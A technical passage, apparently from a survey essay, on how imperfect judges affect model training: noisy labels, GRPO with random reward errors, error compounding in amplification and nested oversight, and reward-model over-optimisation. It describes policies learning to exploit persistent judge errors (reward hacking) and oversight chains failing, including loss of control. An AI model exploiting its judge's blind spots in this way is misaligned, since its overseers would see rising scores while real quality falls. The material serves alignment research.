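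Their remedy changes the loss, the penalty that a model in training pays for a prediction. Let L(good) and L(bad) be the loss on some prediction if the item is good or bad. When the judge accepts the item, the model pays

[(1 − FPR) × L(good) − (1 − TPR) × L(bad)] / J

and when the judge rejects it, the model pays

[TPR × L(bad) − FPR × L(good)] / J

Suppose a judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, so J is 0.6, and a prediction has a loss of 0.2 if the program is good and 1.8 if it is bad. The corrected loss is −0.07 after an acceptance and 2.6 after a rejection. If the program is good, the judge accepts it 90% of the time, and the average corrected loss is 0.9 × (−0.07) + 0.1 × 2.6, which is 0.2. If the program is bad, the judge accepts it 30% of the time, and the average is 0.3 × (−0.07) + 0.7 × 2.6, which is 1.8. On average, the corrected loss equals the loss under correct labels.

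The correction makes individual losses vary more, widening the gap between the two possible values from 1.6 to 2.67, a factor of 1/J. Averaging out the extra variation takes about 1/J² times as much data. When both flip rates equal h, J is 1 − 2h, so the data requirement grows by about 1/(1 − 2h)², the same factor as in Angluin and Laird's result.

Natarajan and colleagues also found a simpler remedy, which is to weight the model's training mistakes according to the judge's verdict. Without any correction, a model trained on this judge's verdicts would learn to accept any program with more than a one-in-three chance of being good. Weighting mistakes by 0.6 on programs the judge rejected and by 0.4 on those it accepted moves the threshold back to one half. A developer who doesn't know the flip rates can tune the weights on held-out data. On an artificial dataset, the two methods reached over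 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

### Mislabelled images

Neural networks can tolerate far more noise than this without any correction. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) diluted sets of correctly labelled images with randomly labelled ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network trained with 100 random labels per correct one still recognised 91% of test digits. Since a random label is right one time in ten, about 11 of every 101 labels were correct. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels per correct one. On the much larger ImageNet, with five random labels per correct one, the right answer was among the network's top five guesses 70% of the time.

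The network needed more data when more of the labels were random. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, it needed 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and 10,000 when each came with fifty. Counting the random labels too, the training set grew from 22,000 labels to 510,000, or 23 times. The inverse-square rule predicts almost the same increase, because a label's edge over guessing fell from 1/11 to 1/51, and (51/11)² is about 21.

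Rolnick and colleagues attribute this tolerance to training in batches. Random labels in a batch largely cancel out, while the correct ones add up, so larger batches help. In one test, each image had a single fixed label, either right or random, and the results were essentially the same as when each image appeared many times with different labels. A wrong label on one picture of a 7 does little damage if other pictures of a 7 have different labels. Training also worked when the wrong labels favored one particular digit, until that digit was nearly as common a label as the right one.

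Later theoretical work supported these results. Priebe, Huang and colleagues proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) that certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as data grow, with no correction for wrong labels. This holds if the errors are spread evenly over the K classes and fewer than (K − 1)/K of the labels are wrong. The limit is 90% with ten classes and again one half with two.

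### From labels to rewards

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates the answers that the judge scores, so the training data change as the policy changes. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad and colleagues work out how random errors by the judge affect training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

Let p be the share of bad answers among those the policy gives to a prompt. The judge gives a reward of 1 to an answer it accepts and 0 to one it rejects. The average reward is then

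q = TPR × (1 − p) + FPR × p = TPR − Jp

and the standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(q(1 − q)). Once GRPO has normalised the rewards within a large group, a good answer has an average advantage of (TPR − q)/σ, which equals Jp/σ, and a bad answer has one of (FPR − q)/σ, which equals −J(1 − p)/σ. The gap between them is

Jp/σ + J(1 − p)/σ = J/σ

If half the answers are bad, a judge with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 produces a gap of 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. A perfect judge produces a gap of 2.

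To find how far this gap moves the policy, write p as 1/(1 + e^−z), so that a higher z means more bad answers. With a learning rate of η, an average training step changes z by −η p(1 − p) J/σ. The factor p(1 − p) is there because GRPO learns from the contrast between good and bad answers, which is greatest when they are equally common. A small change in z in turn changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Putting the two together gives the speed at which the share of bad answers changes:

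dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

As long as the policy gives some good and some bad answers, everything on the right-hand side except J has a fixed sign. If J is above 0, p falls toward 0, and the policy ends up as good as it would have with a perfect judge. If J is 0, p has no tendency to rise or fall, but chance variation in small groups still moves it, an effect Rad and colleagues compare to genetic drift. If J is below 0, p rises toward 1 and the policy collapses.

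By this reasoning, a judge that accepts 55% of good answers and 45% of bad ones will eventually train a policy that makes no mistakes. The result still holds when a problem has many right and wrong approaches, because these add only a positive factor to the equation. However, the right approach that was most common at the start crowds out the other right ones.

A loss correction like Natarajan and colleagues' would do nothing here when J is positive. The equivalent for rewards replaces r with (r − FPR)/J, but GRPO's normalisation removes any constant shift or positive scaling. The correction matters when J is negative, because dividing by J then reverses every verdict. A judge with a J of −0.3 is therefore as useful as one with a J of 0.3 if the developer knows the sign.

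### When training stops early

Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. (The formula next to this estimate is upside down, since speed rises with J and time with 1/J.) The true slowdown also depends on σ and on how good the policy has to become. Solving the equation for a policy that starts with 10% good answers, with η at 0.01, gives these numbers of steps:

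| Good answers reach | Perfect judge | TPR 0.8, FPR 0.2 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 530 | 1,040 | 1.9 times |
| 90% | 1,070 | 2,070 | 1.9 times |
| 99% | 2,500 | 8,580 | 3.4 times |

A developer who can afford only 1,070 training steps gets a policy that is right 90% of the time with the perfect judge and 52% of the time with the noisy one. Training with the noisy judge would also reach 90% eventually, but the developer has to use the policy as it stands after 1,070 steps.

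Judge errors especially slow the last few points of accuracy gains. When a perfect judge scores a nearly perfect policy, almost every reward is 1 and the standard deviation of rewards, σ, is close to 0, so the rare bad answer gets a large negative advantage and GRPO suppresses it strongly. A judge that wrongly rejects some good answers keeps σ well above 0, which weakens this suppression. Late in training, the share of bad answers falls as 1/t² with training time t if the judge never rejects a good answer, but only as 1/t if it sometimes does. Cutting the remaining errors to a tenth takes about three times as much training in the first case and ten times as much in the second.

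Even these figures are optimistic, because the equation describes average progress and ignores the random variation that comes from small groups. Suppose J drops to a tenth of its value while σ stays about the same. The same average progress then takes ten times as many steps, and the random movement of the policy builds up over those extra steps. Keeping that movement at its original size also requires groups ten times as large, so training needs 100 times as many scored answers, the same multiple as for labels that flip 45% of the time.

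More training can't always make up the difference. Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and Rad and colleagues show that training then settles where the penalty balances the reward:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) − k (J/σ) p(1 − p)

Here p₀ is the starting share of bad answers and k is the strength of the reward relative to the penalty. If p₀ is 0.5 and k is 10, the policy trained with the perfect judge settles at 7% bad answers, and the one trained with the noisy judge settles at 15%. J still determines whether the policy improves, but noise now affects the final share of bad answers as well as the speed of learning.

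### The code-generation experiment

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They checked each program with unit tests, then randomly flipped the results at chosen rates. They trained the model using GRPO, with eight sampled programs per problem and no penalty for diverging from the starting model. Each setting was run five times for 1,410 steps. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on its first attempt.

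| J | TPR | FPR | Problems solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

As the theory predicts, the policy improved whenever J was positive, barely changed when J was 0 and collapsed when J was negative. The experiment doesn't show that the noisy runs would have caught up with the clean one. After 1,410 steps, the judge with a J of 0.7 had produced less than three quarters of the perfect judge's improvement, and Rad and colleagues take no position on what longer training would do. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* reports that its own runs were consistent with slower learning, but those runs also had fixed budgets.

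The collapse was much faster than the equation predicts. At the starting accuracy, J/σ is about −0.2 for the judge with a J of −0.1, and 0.7 or 1.6 for the two judges with a J of 0.3. The misleading judge should therefore have harmed the model more slowly than the other two improved it, yet it destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing model wrote longer answers, some of which exceeded the length limit and received no reward even if they were on the right track. That would have lowered J further.

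The two judges with a J of 0.3 also differed, with the one that rejected 70% of good programs doing better than the one that accepted 70% of bad ones. Rad and colleagues link this to the late-training rates of 1/t and 1/t², but those rates imply the opposite, since wrongly rejecting good answers slows the final stage. J/σ explains the difference better. When most programs are bad, a judge that never accepts a bad one gives out few rewards, which keeps σ small and makes each reward count for more. Once 90% of the programs are good, the comparison reverses, with a J/σ of about 0.7 for the strict judge and 1.8 for the lenient one.

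The strict judge and the judge with a J of 0.7 both have a J/σ of about 1.5, so by that measure alone, learning should have started out equally fast with both. Small groups probably slowed it with the strict judge. On a problem the model solves 12.8% of the time, this judge accepts only 3.8% of programs, so 73% of groups of eight contain no accepted program. *Checking the Checkers* notes that groups whose answers all receive the same reward provide no gradient, so the policy learns nothing from them. With the other judge, only about 6% of groups would provide no gradient.

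### What the result assumes

The prediction that the policy eventually becomes perfect depends on long training, small learning steps, and groups large enough for the averages to hold. J can change during training, but it has to stay above 0.

The policy also has to produce a correct answer occasionally. If p is 1, the equation gives no movement, because reinforcement learning can't discover a solution that the policy never tries. A very low success rate is nearly as bad. If a policy is right once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will contain a correct answer. The other groups have no effect if the judge is perfect. But if the judge accepts 20% of bad answers, 83% of those groups contain a mix of rewards, and each mixed group pushes the policy in a direction unrelated to correctness.

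The most demanding assumption is that the judge is equally likely to err on every good answer, and equally likely on every bad one. A bad answer that crashes on an empty list, for example, must have the same chance of acceptance as one that prints nonsense. According to *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), corrections for noisy rewards similarly assume that errors are independent and identically distributed, and also that developers can estimate the error rates accurately.

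Angluin and Laird give a small example of how learning can fail when the error rate differs between items, even if no adversary chooses the errors. There are two kinds of item, a and b, and the correct rule accepts both. Item a makes up 10% of the data and its label is wrong 60% of the time, while b makes up 90% and its label is wrong 48% of the time. Overall, 49.2% of the labels are wrong, which is less than half, and the correct rule disagrees with those labels. A rule that accepts b and rejects a disagrees with only 47.2%. A learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements therefore chooses the wrong one, and more data makes this more likely.

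## The view that errors multiply in long chains of judgments

A wrong subanswer in amplification can go straight into the final answer, whereas a wrong verdict in training is one of thousands, and the right ones can outweigh it. Paul Christiano, a co-author of both the debate and the amplification papers, described this danger in 2016 with an example that is retold in *Iterated Amplification*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA. If a model misbehaves 1% of the time, and a decision combines ten of its calls and fails if any one of them does, the decision goes wrong 9.6% of the time.

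Repeated rounds raise the failure rate much further. If a new model learns to imitate those ten-call decisions, including their failures, a decision that combines ten of the new model's calls fails 63% of the time. Christiano warned that even a tiny failure rate could approach 100% this way. With ten calls per decision, a rate of one in a million grows to 9.5% after five rounds, 63% after six and more than 99.99% after seven.

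### Chains and trees

Suppose a decision takes n calls, each call fails independently with probability e, and the decision is right only if every call is. The chance of success is then

(1 − e)^n ≤ exp(−ne)

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives the bound on the right, which is almost exact when e is small. Success therefore depends on little besides the product of n and e:

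| Calls | 1% fail | 0.1% fail | 0.01% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36.8% | 90.5% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to calculate how long a chain can get before its chance of success falls to s. The limit is ln(s)/ln(1 − e) calls, where e is the failure rate per call. The chance of success falls to 50% after 69 calls at a 1% failure rate and after 693 calls at 0.1%. Sinha and colleagues treat this as good news, because raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small gain but allows chains ten times as long.

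Amplification usually produces a tree of questions. If every question splits into b subquestions and the splitting goes d levels deep, the bottom level has b^d questions. At a failure rate of e, the expected number of failures among them is e × b^d. With three subquestions per question, five levels and a 1% failure rate, the bottom level has 243 questions and 2.4 expected failures. The chance that none of the 243 fails is 0.99^243, or 9%. The 121 calls that split questions and combine subanswers can fail too, which lowers the chance of no failures to 2.6%. Even ignoring those calls, a sixth level would reduce the 9% to less than 0.1%.

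### What the arithmetic takes for granted

These percentages assume that failures are independent. If each of ten calls fails 1% of the time, the chance that all ten succeed is 90.4% if failures are independent, 99% if the calls always fail together, and 90% if no two ever fail at once. Independence is therefore close to the worst case for a short chain, but for 69 calls the range is much wider, from 31% to 99%. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, call the formula only a baseline because failures depend on one another and agents can recover from them.

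The formula also assumes that every call is necessary. Arbuzov (2025) argues in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that the reliability of text written by language models depends on only a handful of decision points. This contradicts the common argument that long outputs must go wrong because each token, a word or piece of a word, has some chance of being wrong. If only ten of a hundred calls are critical, a 1% failure rate leaves a 90% chance of success, compared with 37% if all of them are. If the number of critical points stops growing as the output gets longer, the chance of success stops falling.

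Whether this helps amplification depends on the question. In the prime-counting example from *AI safety via debate*, one wrong count makes the total wrong. Christiano and colleagues' example is a comparison of two transit system designs, with subquestions about routes, construction costs and disruption. A poor estimate of maintenance costs may not change which design is judged better.

The damage from errors also depends on how the calls are connected. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which researchers injected faults into the messages between agents. Teams that worked in sequence or in a hierarchy completed about 3% of their tasks, while teams with a flat structure completed 53% because the evidence could reach its destination by another path. A tree of subquestions is a hierarchy, and each subanswer normally has only one path to the top.

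The view that errors multiply also assumes a constant failure rate. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but its chance of a flawless run fell below one half within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99%, that would have taken 69 turns. Accuracy declined over a long conversation even when the team replaced the model's earlier answers with correct ones, and it declined further when they planted wrong answers. Larger models were just as vulnerable to the planted errors, but models that reason before they answer were not. An error that makes later errors more likely does no extra harm if it has already ruined the chain, but it makes recovery harder when recovery is possible.

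Wang and colleagues use a simple model to illustrate how much recovery could help. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps if errors are never repaired, compared with about 60% if each step has a 25% chance of repairing an existing error. The parameters are invented, so these figures show only how sensitive the result is to recovery.

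Agents seem to miss many opportunities to recover. Wang and colleagues had the language model Claude annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. Since the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents recover.

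Christiano and colleagues' own amplification experiments went well. On a task that required applying a permutation up to 63 times, each level of splitting needed several correct answers from the level below, which made it less accurate than that level, but only slightly. However, the conditions were unusually favorable. The simplest lookups always returned the correct answer, so the bottom of the tree had no errors. On some tasks, the program that split the questions also checked the subanswers. When it looked for the shortest path through a network, for example, it tested whether the proposed next point was adjacent to the current one, and gave no answer if it wasn't.

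### Nested oversight

In nested oversight, a developer uses a trusted weak model to oversee a somewhat stronger one. If this works, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees an even stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calculates how often the whole chain would succeed.

They treat each step as a game between the overseer and the model it oversees, and they rate the players in Elo points, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss. An overseer with a rating of E_G beats a model with a rating of E_H with probability

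p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Each model has separate ratings for overseeing and for being overseen, because a game may favour one side. It also has a general rating, taken from a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. A chain succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for its steps.

The simplest case is one where a point of general rating is worth one point in the game for both sides. Let Δ be the general gap between the first overseer and the final model, and let A be the rating advantage that the game gives an overseer over a model of equal general strength. With n equal steps, each overseer faces a model Δ/n points stronger than itself, and the chance that all the steps succeed is

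P(n) = [1 + 10^((Δ/n − A)/400)]^(−n)

Here is the result when Δ is 800 and A is 600:

| Steps | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 91% | 68% |
| 10 | 95% | 61% |
| 50 | 97% | 18% |

Smaller steps help at first because each overseer faces a weaker opponent. But even with a 600-point advantage, an overseer loses about 3% of its games against a model of its own strength, so each step succeeds at most about 97% of the time. Beyond four steps, the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps.

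The best number of steps depends on the game. If neither side has an advantage at equal strength, a single step is best. In that case, with a gap of 400 points, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps succeed 6% of the time. As the overseer's advantage grows without limit, the best number of steps approaches Δ × ln(10)/400, where Δ is the gap in points, or one step for every 174 points of the gap.

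Engels and colleagues then replaced these simple values with ratings they had fitted to real games between language models. For a final model rated 400 points above the first overseer, and with the best number of steps, the chance of success was 51.7% for debate. For the other three games it was between 9.4% and 13.5%, and it fell further for stronger final models.

The debate figure is less encouraging than it looks because a judge that picks a side at random wins a single debate half the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games. All four figures are also extrapolations. The strongest model in the study was only 274 points above the weakest, and Engels and colleagues played single steps and multiplied the results. They acknowledge that dependencies between real steps could make errors either compound or shrink.

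The same arithmetic applies to a developer who repeats the whole procedure for each new generation of models. If each repetition has a 5% chance of causing a permanent loss of control, the chance that the developer is still in control falls below one half after fourteen repetitions.

A few experiments have trained such chains, with each model labelling data for the next. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), intermediate models helped with chess puzzles, made little difference on language tasks and did not help with reward modelling. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) reports that adding one intermediate model between a weak supervisor and Mistral-7B improved Mistral-7B's performance and lowered its scores for deceiving the supervisor. These results fit the calculation that one large step is sometimes worse than two small ones, but the chains are too short to show much about how errors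 build up over many steps.

### Where the two views part

Suppose a judge accepts 99% of good answers and 1% of bad ones, so its J is 0.98. *Rate or Fate?* predicts that a policy trained with this judge would improve almost as fast as one trained with a perfect judge. But if each call in the five-level tree above has a 1% error rate, there is a 91% chance that at least one of the 243 bottom answers is wrong. Keeping that chance down to 10% would require an error rate of about 0.04% per call, and each further level would cut the permitted rate to a third.

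On the first view, any random error rate that leaves J above zero is eventually tolerable. On the second, the tolerable rate depends on the tree's depth, so a judge whose errors are harmless in one round can still cause oversight to fail in a deep tree. More training examples don't help if the failures occur when the tree is in use.

The two views conflict when a new model learns from the tree's answers, because training may filter out some of the errors. Suppose the new model learns a share s of the errors in its training data. If each answer combines b calls, one round changes a small failure rate e to about s × b × e. The rate grows if s is above 1/b and shrinks if s is below it. With ten calls per answer, training has to remove more than nine tenths of the errors for the rate to shrink. Christiano's warning assumes that the model imitates everything, so s is 1. Christiano made an exception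 for reinforcement learning on an overseer's approval. There, a 1% failure rate changes the average reward for an action by only about 0.01, so the model should still learn to avoid very bad actions.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives some evidence about s. Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels often matched those labels more closely than the labels matched the truth, so they must have copied some of the mistakes. Larger models copied fewer mistakes. The strong models also generalized better when the weak model's errors were hard to imitate. Random errors are hard to imitate because they have no pattern, unlike an error that the weak model makes on every item of a certain kind.

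## The view that training finds the errors a judge always makes

Suppose one judge accepts a random 5% of bad answers, while another accepts only bad answers of a certain kind, which make up 5% of the total, and accepts them every time. Both have an FPR of 0.05, and in a fixed batch they let through the same number of bad answers. But in training, the policy produces the answers being judged, and it can learn to give more of the kind that the second judge always accepts. On this view, a judge's average error rate is a poor guide to how training will end.

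### When an adversary places the errors

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li studied the worst case for learning from examples, in which an adversary corrupts some of them. With some fixed probability, the adversary replaces an example with any item and label of its choice. It knows the correct rule and has unlimited computing power. They proved that a learner aiming for an error below e cannot succeed if the corrupted share is e/(1 + e) or more. For an error of 10%, the limit is 9.1%. By contrast, Angluin and Laird's learner can reach any accuracy with almost half its labels flipped at random.

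*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a short version of the proof that needs only two kinds of item. Suppose 10% of programs have to handle an empty list, and two candidate rules give opposite verdicts on these programs but agree on all others. Whenever the adversary gets a turn, it supplies an empty-list program with the wrong label. If it gets 9.1% of the turns, these make up 9.1% of the data. Correctly labelled empty-list programs make up 10% of the remaining 90.9%, which is also 9.1% of all the data. The data look the same whichever rule is correct, so more data don't help, and a learner that picks the wrong rule is wrong on 10% of programs.

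This limit applies to learners that give a fixed verdict on each item. A learner that tosses a coin on the empty-list programs errs on only 5% of all programs, whichever rule is correct. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) presents an algorithm that also halves the error in the general case, using a reasonable amount of data. No learner can do better, so some error remains however much data there is.

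The damage comes mainly from the adversary's choice of items. Diochnos describes a weaker adversary that gets its turns at random and can only decide whether to flip the current label. This adversary is no worse than random noise, because each label it leaves alone helps the correct rule at least as much as a flipped one would. An adversary that can choose which items to mislabel is far more dangerous. In Diochnos's example, it picks kinds of item that make up a share e of the data and flips just over half of their labels. A learner that minimises disagreements then gets all those items wrong. Causing a 10% error this way requires flipping little more than 5% of the labels.

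A judge that errs persistently also does so on particular kinds of item, though without any such intention. In reinforcement learning, the policy then determines how often those kinds come up, much as a debater can steer a judge toward questions the judge gets wrong.

### Selecting from mostly wrong answers

When only 1% of programs worked, a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 passed mostly broken ones. Halving the FPR to 0.05 raises J to 0.85, but still only 15% of the answers the judge accepts are correct. Out of 10,000 answers from a policy that is right 1% of the time, it accepts 90 correct ones and 495 wrong ones.

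Keeping only the answers the judge accepts multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by the ratio of the judge's true positive rate (TPR) to its false positive rate (FPR). Here that ratio is 18, so the odds rise from 1:99 to 18:99. For 90% of the accepted answers to be correct, the ratio would have to be 891, which requires an FPR of about 0.1% at the same TPR.

If the judge's errors are random, the developer can call it again and keep only the answers that pass every time. Each extra call multiplies the odds that a passing answer is correct by 18, so 77% of answers that pass two calls are correct, and 98% of those that pass three. If the errors are persistent, the same 90 correct and 495 wrong answers pass every call, and the share that is correct stays at 15%.

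If the developer instead trains the policy on the accepted answers, the result depends on whether the 495 wrong ones have anything in common. If the policy can't learn what made the judge accept them, its next wrong answers will again pass 5% of the time. The correct share then climbs from 15% to 77% and 98% over the next two rounds, as the view that random errors only slow learning predicts. If the 495 share a feature the policy can learn, it will produce more wrong answers with that feature.

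### A rare error that takes over

In this example with invented numbers, the judge accepts 90% of correct answers, 5% of ordinary wrong answers, and 97% of a rare kind of wrong answer. At the start, 1% of the policy's answers are correct, as before, and 0.1% are the rare kind of wrong answer. In each round, the policy trains on the accepted answers and then produces each kind in the same proportion as it appeared among them.

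| Round | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Rare wrong | Judge accepts | J on these answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 98.9% | 0.1% | 5.9% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 15.1% | 83.2% | 1.6% | 19.4% | 0.83 |
| 2 | 70.4% | 21.5% | 8.2% | 72.3% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 88.0% | 0.1% | 11.9% | 90.8% | −0.06 |
| 31 | 49.5% | 0.0% | 50.5% | 93.5% | −0.07 |
| 60 | 10.1% | 0.0% | 89.9% | 96.3% | −0.07 |

Training looks like a success for four rounds. After that, the share of correct answers falls, even though the judge accepts more answers every round. The judge hasn't changed, but its J of 0.85 was accurate only for the answers the policy gave before training. Once the ordinary wrong answers have disappeared, nearly all the remaining wrong answers are of the kind the judge accepts 97% of the time. Its FPR rises above its TPR and J turns negative, which is where *Rate or Fate?* predicts that learning reverses.

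Rarity gives only limited protection. If the rare kind of answer started out a hundred times rarer, it would still overtake the correct answers, but in round 93 instead of round 31. The protection is complete only if the policy never produces that kind of answer.

In the illustration, every correct answer has the same 10% chance of rejection. Suppose instead that the judge always accepts nine tenths of correct answers and always rejects the other tenth because they are convoluted. Its TPR is still 0.9, but the policy can now learn to give the plain correct answers, which always pass, and the rare kind of wrong answer slowly disappears. Whether a persistent error takes over depends on whether the judge accepts that kind of wrong answer more often than any kind of correct answer, which can't be determined from the average rates.

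### Over-optimisation of a reward model

A similar rise and fall occurs when a policy trains on a reward model's scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of the 100,000 comparisons that the gold model labelled. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked both scores. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

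They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far the policy had moved, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model, which is zero if the two give every answer the same probability and grows as they diverge. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score R followed

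best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the gain turns into a loss. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it with n up to 60,000.

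Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training but did not over-optimise more, as its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller policy's.

Errors unrelated to quality can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score brings an expected gold gain of

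var(gold) / (var(gold) + var(noise))

This has the same form as the reliability ratio in classical test theory. At a value of 0.5, the gold score rises one point for every two points the proxy score rises, so it grows more slowly but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in those data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped improving the answers.

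*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers, and the reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results too. Correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so length cannot have been the only flaw that training exploited.

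*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a low enough average error in the reward model guarantees a good policy. But a reward model can have a low error on its own data and still produce a policy far worse than the best one, mainly because optimisation changes which outputs the reward model has to score.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Developers often penalise KL divergence to keep the policy near outputs that the reward model scores accurately. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors.

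"Catastrophic Goodhart" models the reward as U = V + X, where V is an output's true value and X is the error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. If the starting model's rewards have a heavy tail, some policies can get an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model. If the heavy tail comes from the errors, these policies' outputs may be no better than the starting model's.

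Such a policy picks a very high threshold t and gives outputs that score above it with a probability of 1/t. Those outputs add about one point or more to the average reward. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

(1/t) × ln[(1/t) / P(U > t)]

where P(U > t) is the starting model's probability of exceeding the threshold. Take a heavy tail in which this probability is 1/t³. The cost is 0.09 at a threshold of 100 and 0.002 at a threshold of 10,000, so it shrinks toward zero. At the higher threshold, the policy behaves like the starting model except that one answer in 10,000 gets an absurdly high score. With a tail of e^−t, which is light, the cost is 0.95 at the lower threshold and 1.0 at the higher one, so the policy can't get its extra point almost for free.

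If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, a KL penalty works well. Kwa and colleagues proved that relaxing the penalty then raises the true value without limit, as long as the true value has no upper bound.

Independence is a strong condition, and a judge that is right on average at every level of quality can still violate it. In one of their examples, true value has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors have a standard deviation of 2 on answers whose true value lies between −1 and 1, and the judge scores all other answers perfectly. If a developer keeps only answers that score above 5, the middling answers among them outnumber the excellent ones by nearly 20,000 to one. Raising the threshold never brings the average true value above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it works out at 1. Either way, stricter selection stops helping.)

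The reward models tested did not appear to have heavy tails. Two open models scored random text, and one of them also scored text from a chatbot. Most of the reward distributions were close to normal. In a search for token sequences with unusually high rewards, mixing the best one found into 1% of a chatbot's outputs would have added about 13 units of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only 0.03. The search could cover only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so it doesn't rule out heavy tails.

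This does not explain why Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the errors depend on quality, with outputs that exploit the proxy also tending to be bad.

A limit on the size of the reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure, and a judge that only accepts or rejects has such a limit built in. The limit doesn't prevent the failure in the table above, where no reward exceeds 1. Clipping large rewards can also create new errors. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to prefer a moderate loss to a huge one.

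### Early stopping, penalties and refreshed judges

A persistent error does little harm if the policy never gets far enough to exploit it. In the illustration, a developer who stopped after four rounds would have a policy that is right 88% of the time, up from 1%. But the judge's acceptance rate keeps rising after that point, so the developer can't use it to decide when to stop. Detecting the decline in accuracy requires correct labels from another source. Accuracy falls only to about 83% by round 10, and it takes roughly 500 labelled answers from each round to detect that drop.

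A KL penalty can have the same effect as stopping training early, without anyone having to decide when to stop. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies an answer's starting probability by e^(kr), where r is the answer's average reward and k is the strength of the reward relative to the penalty. In the illustration, when k is 5, 39% of answers are correct and most of the others are ordinary mistakes. When k is 10, 82% are correct. When k is 100, fewer than 1% are correct and almost all the rest are of the rare wrong kind. A developer would again need correct labels to find the useful range of k.

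In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty was no better than stopping early. At a given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, although they caution that this may depend on the training settings. The proxy score was higher with the penalty at the same distance, which widened the gap between apparent and real quality.

The other remedy is to refresh the judge, by collecting new comparisons of the policy's latest outputs and training a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If m reward models each guide the policy over an equal part of the distance d, the final gold score is

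R = d(α − β ln d + β ln m)

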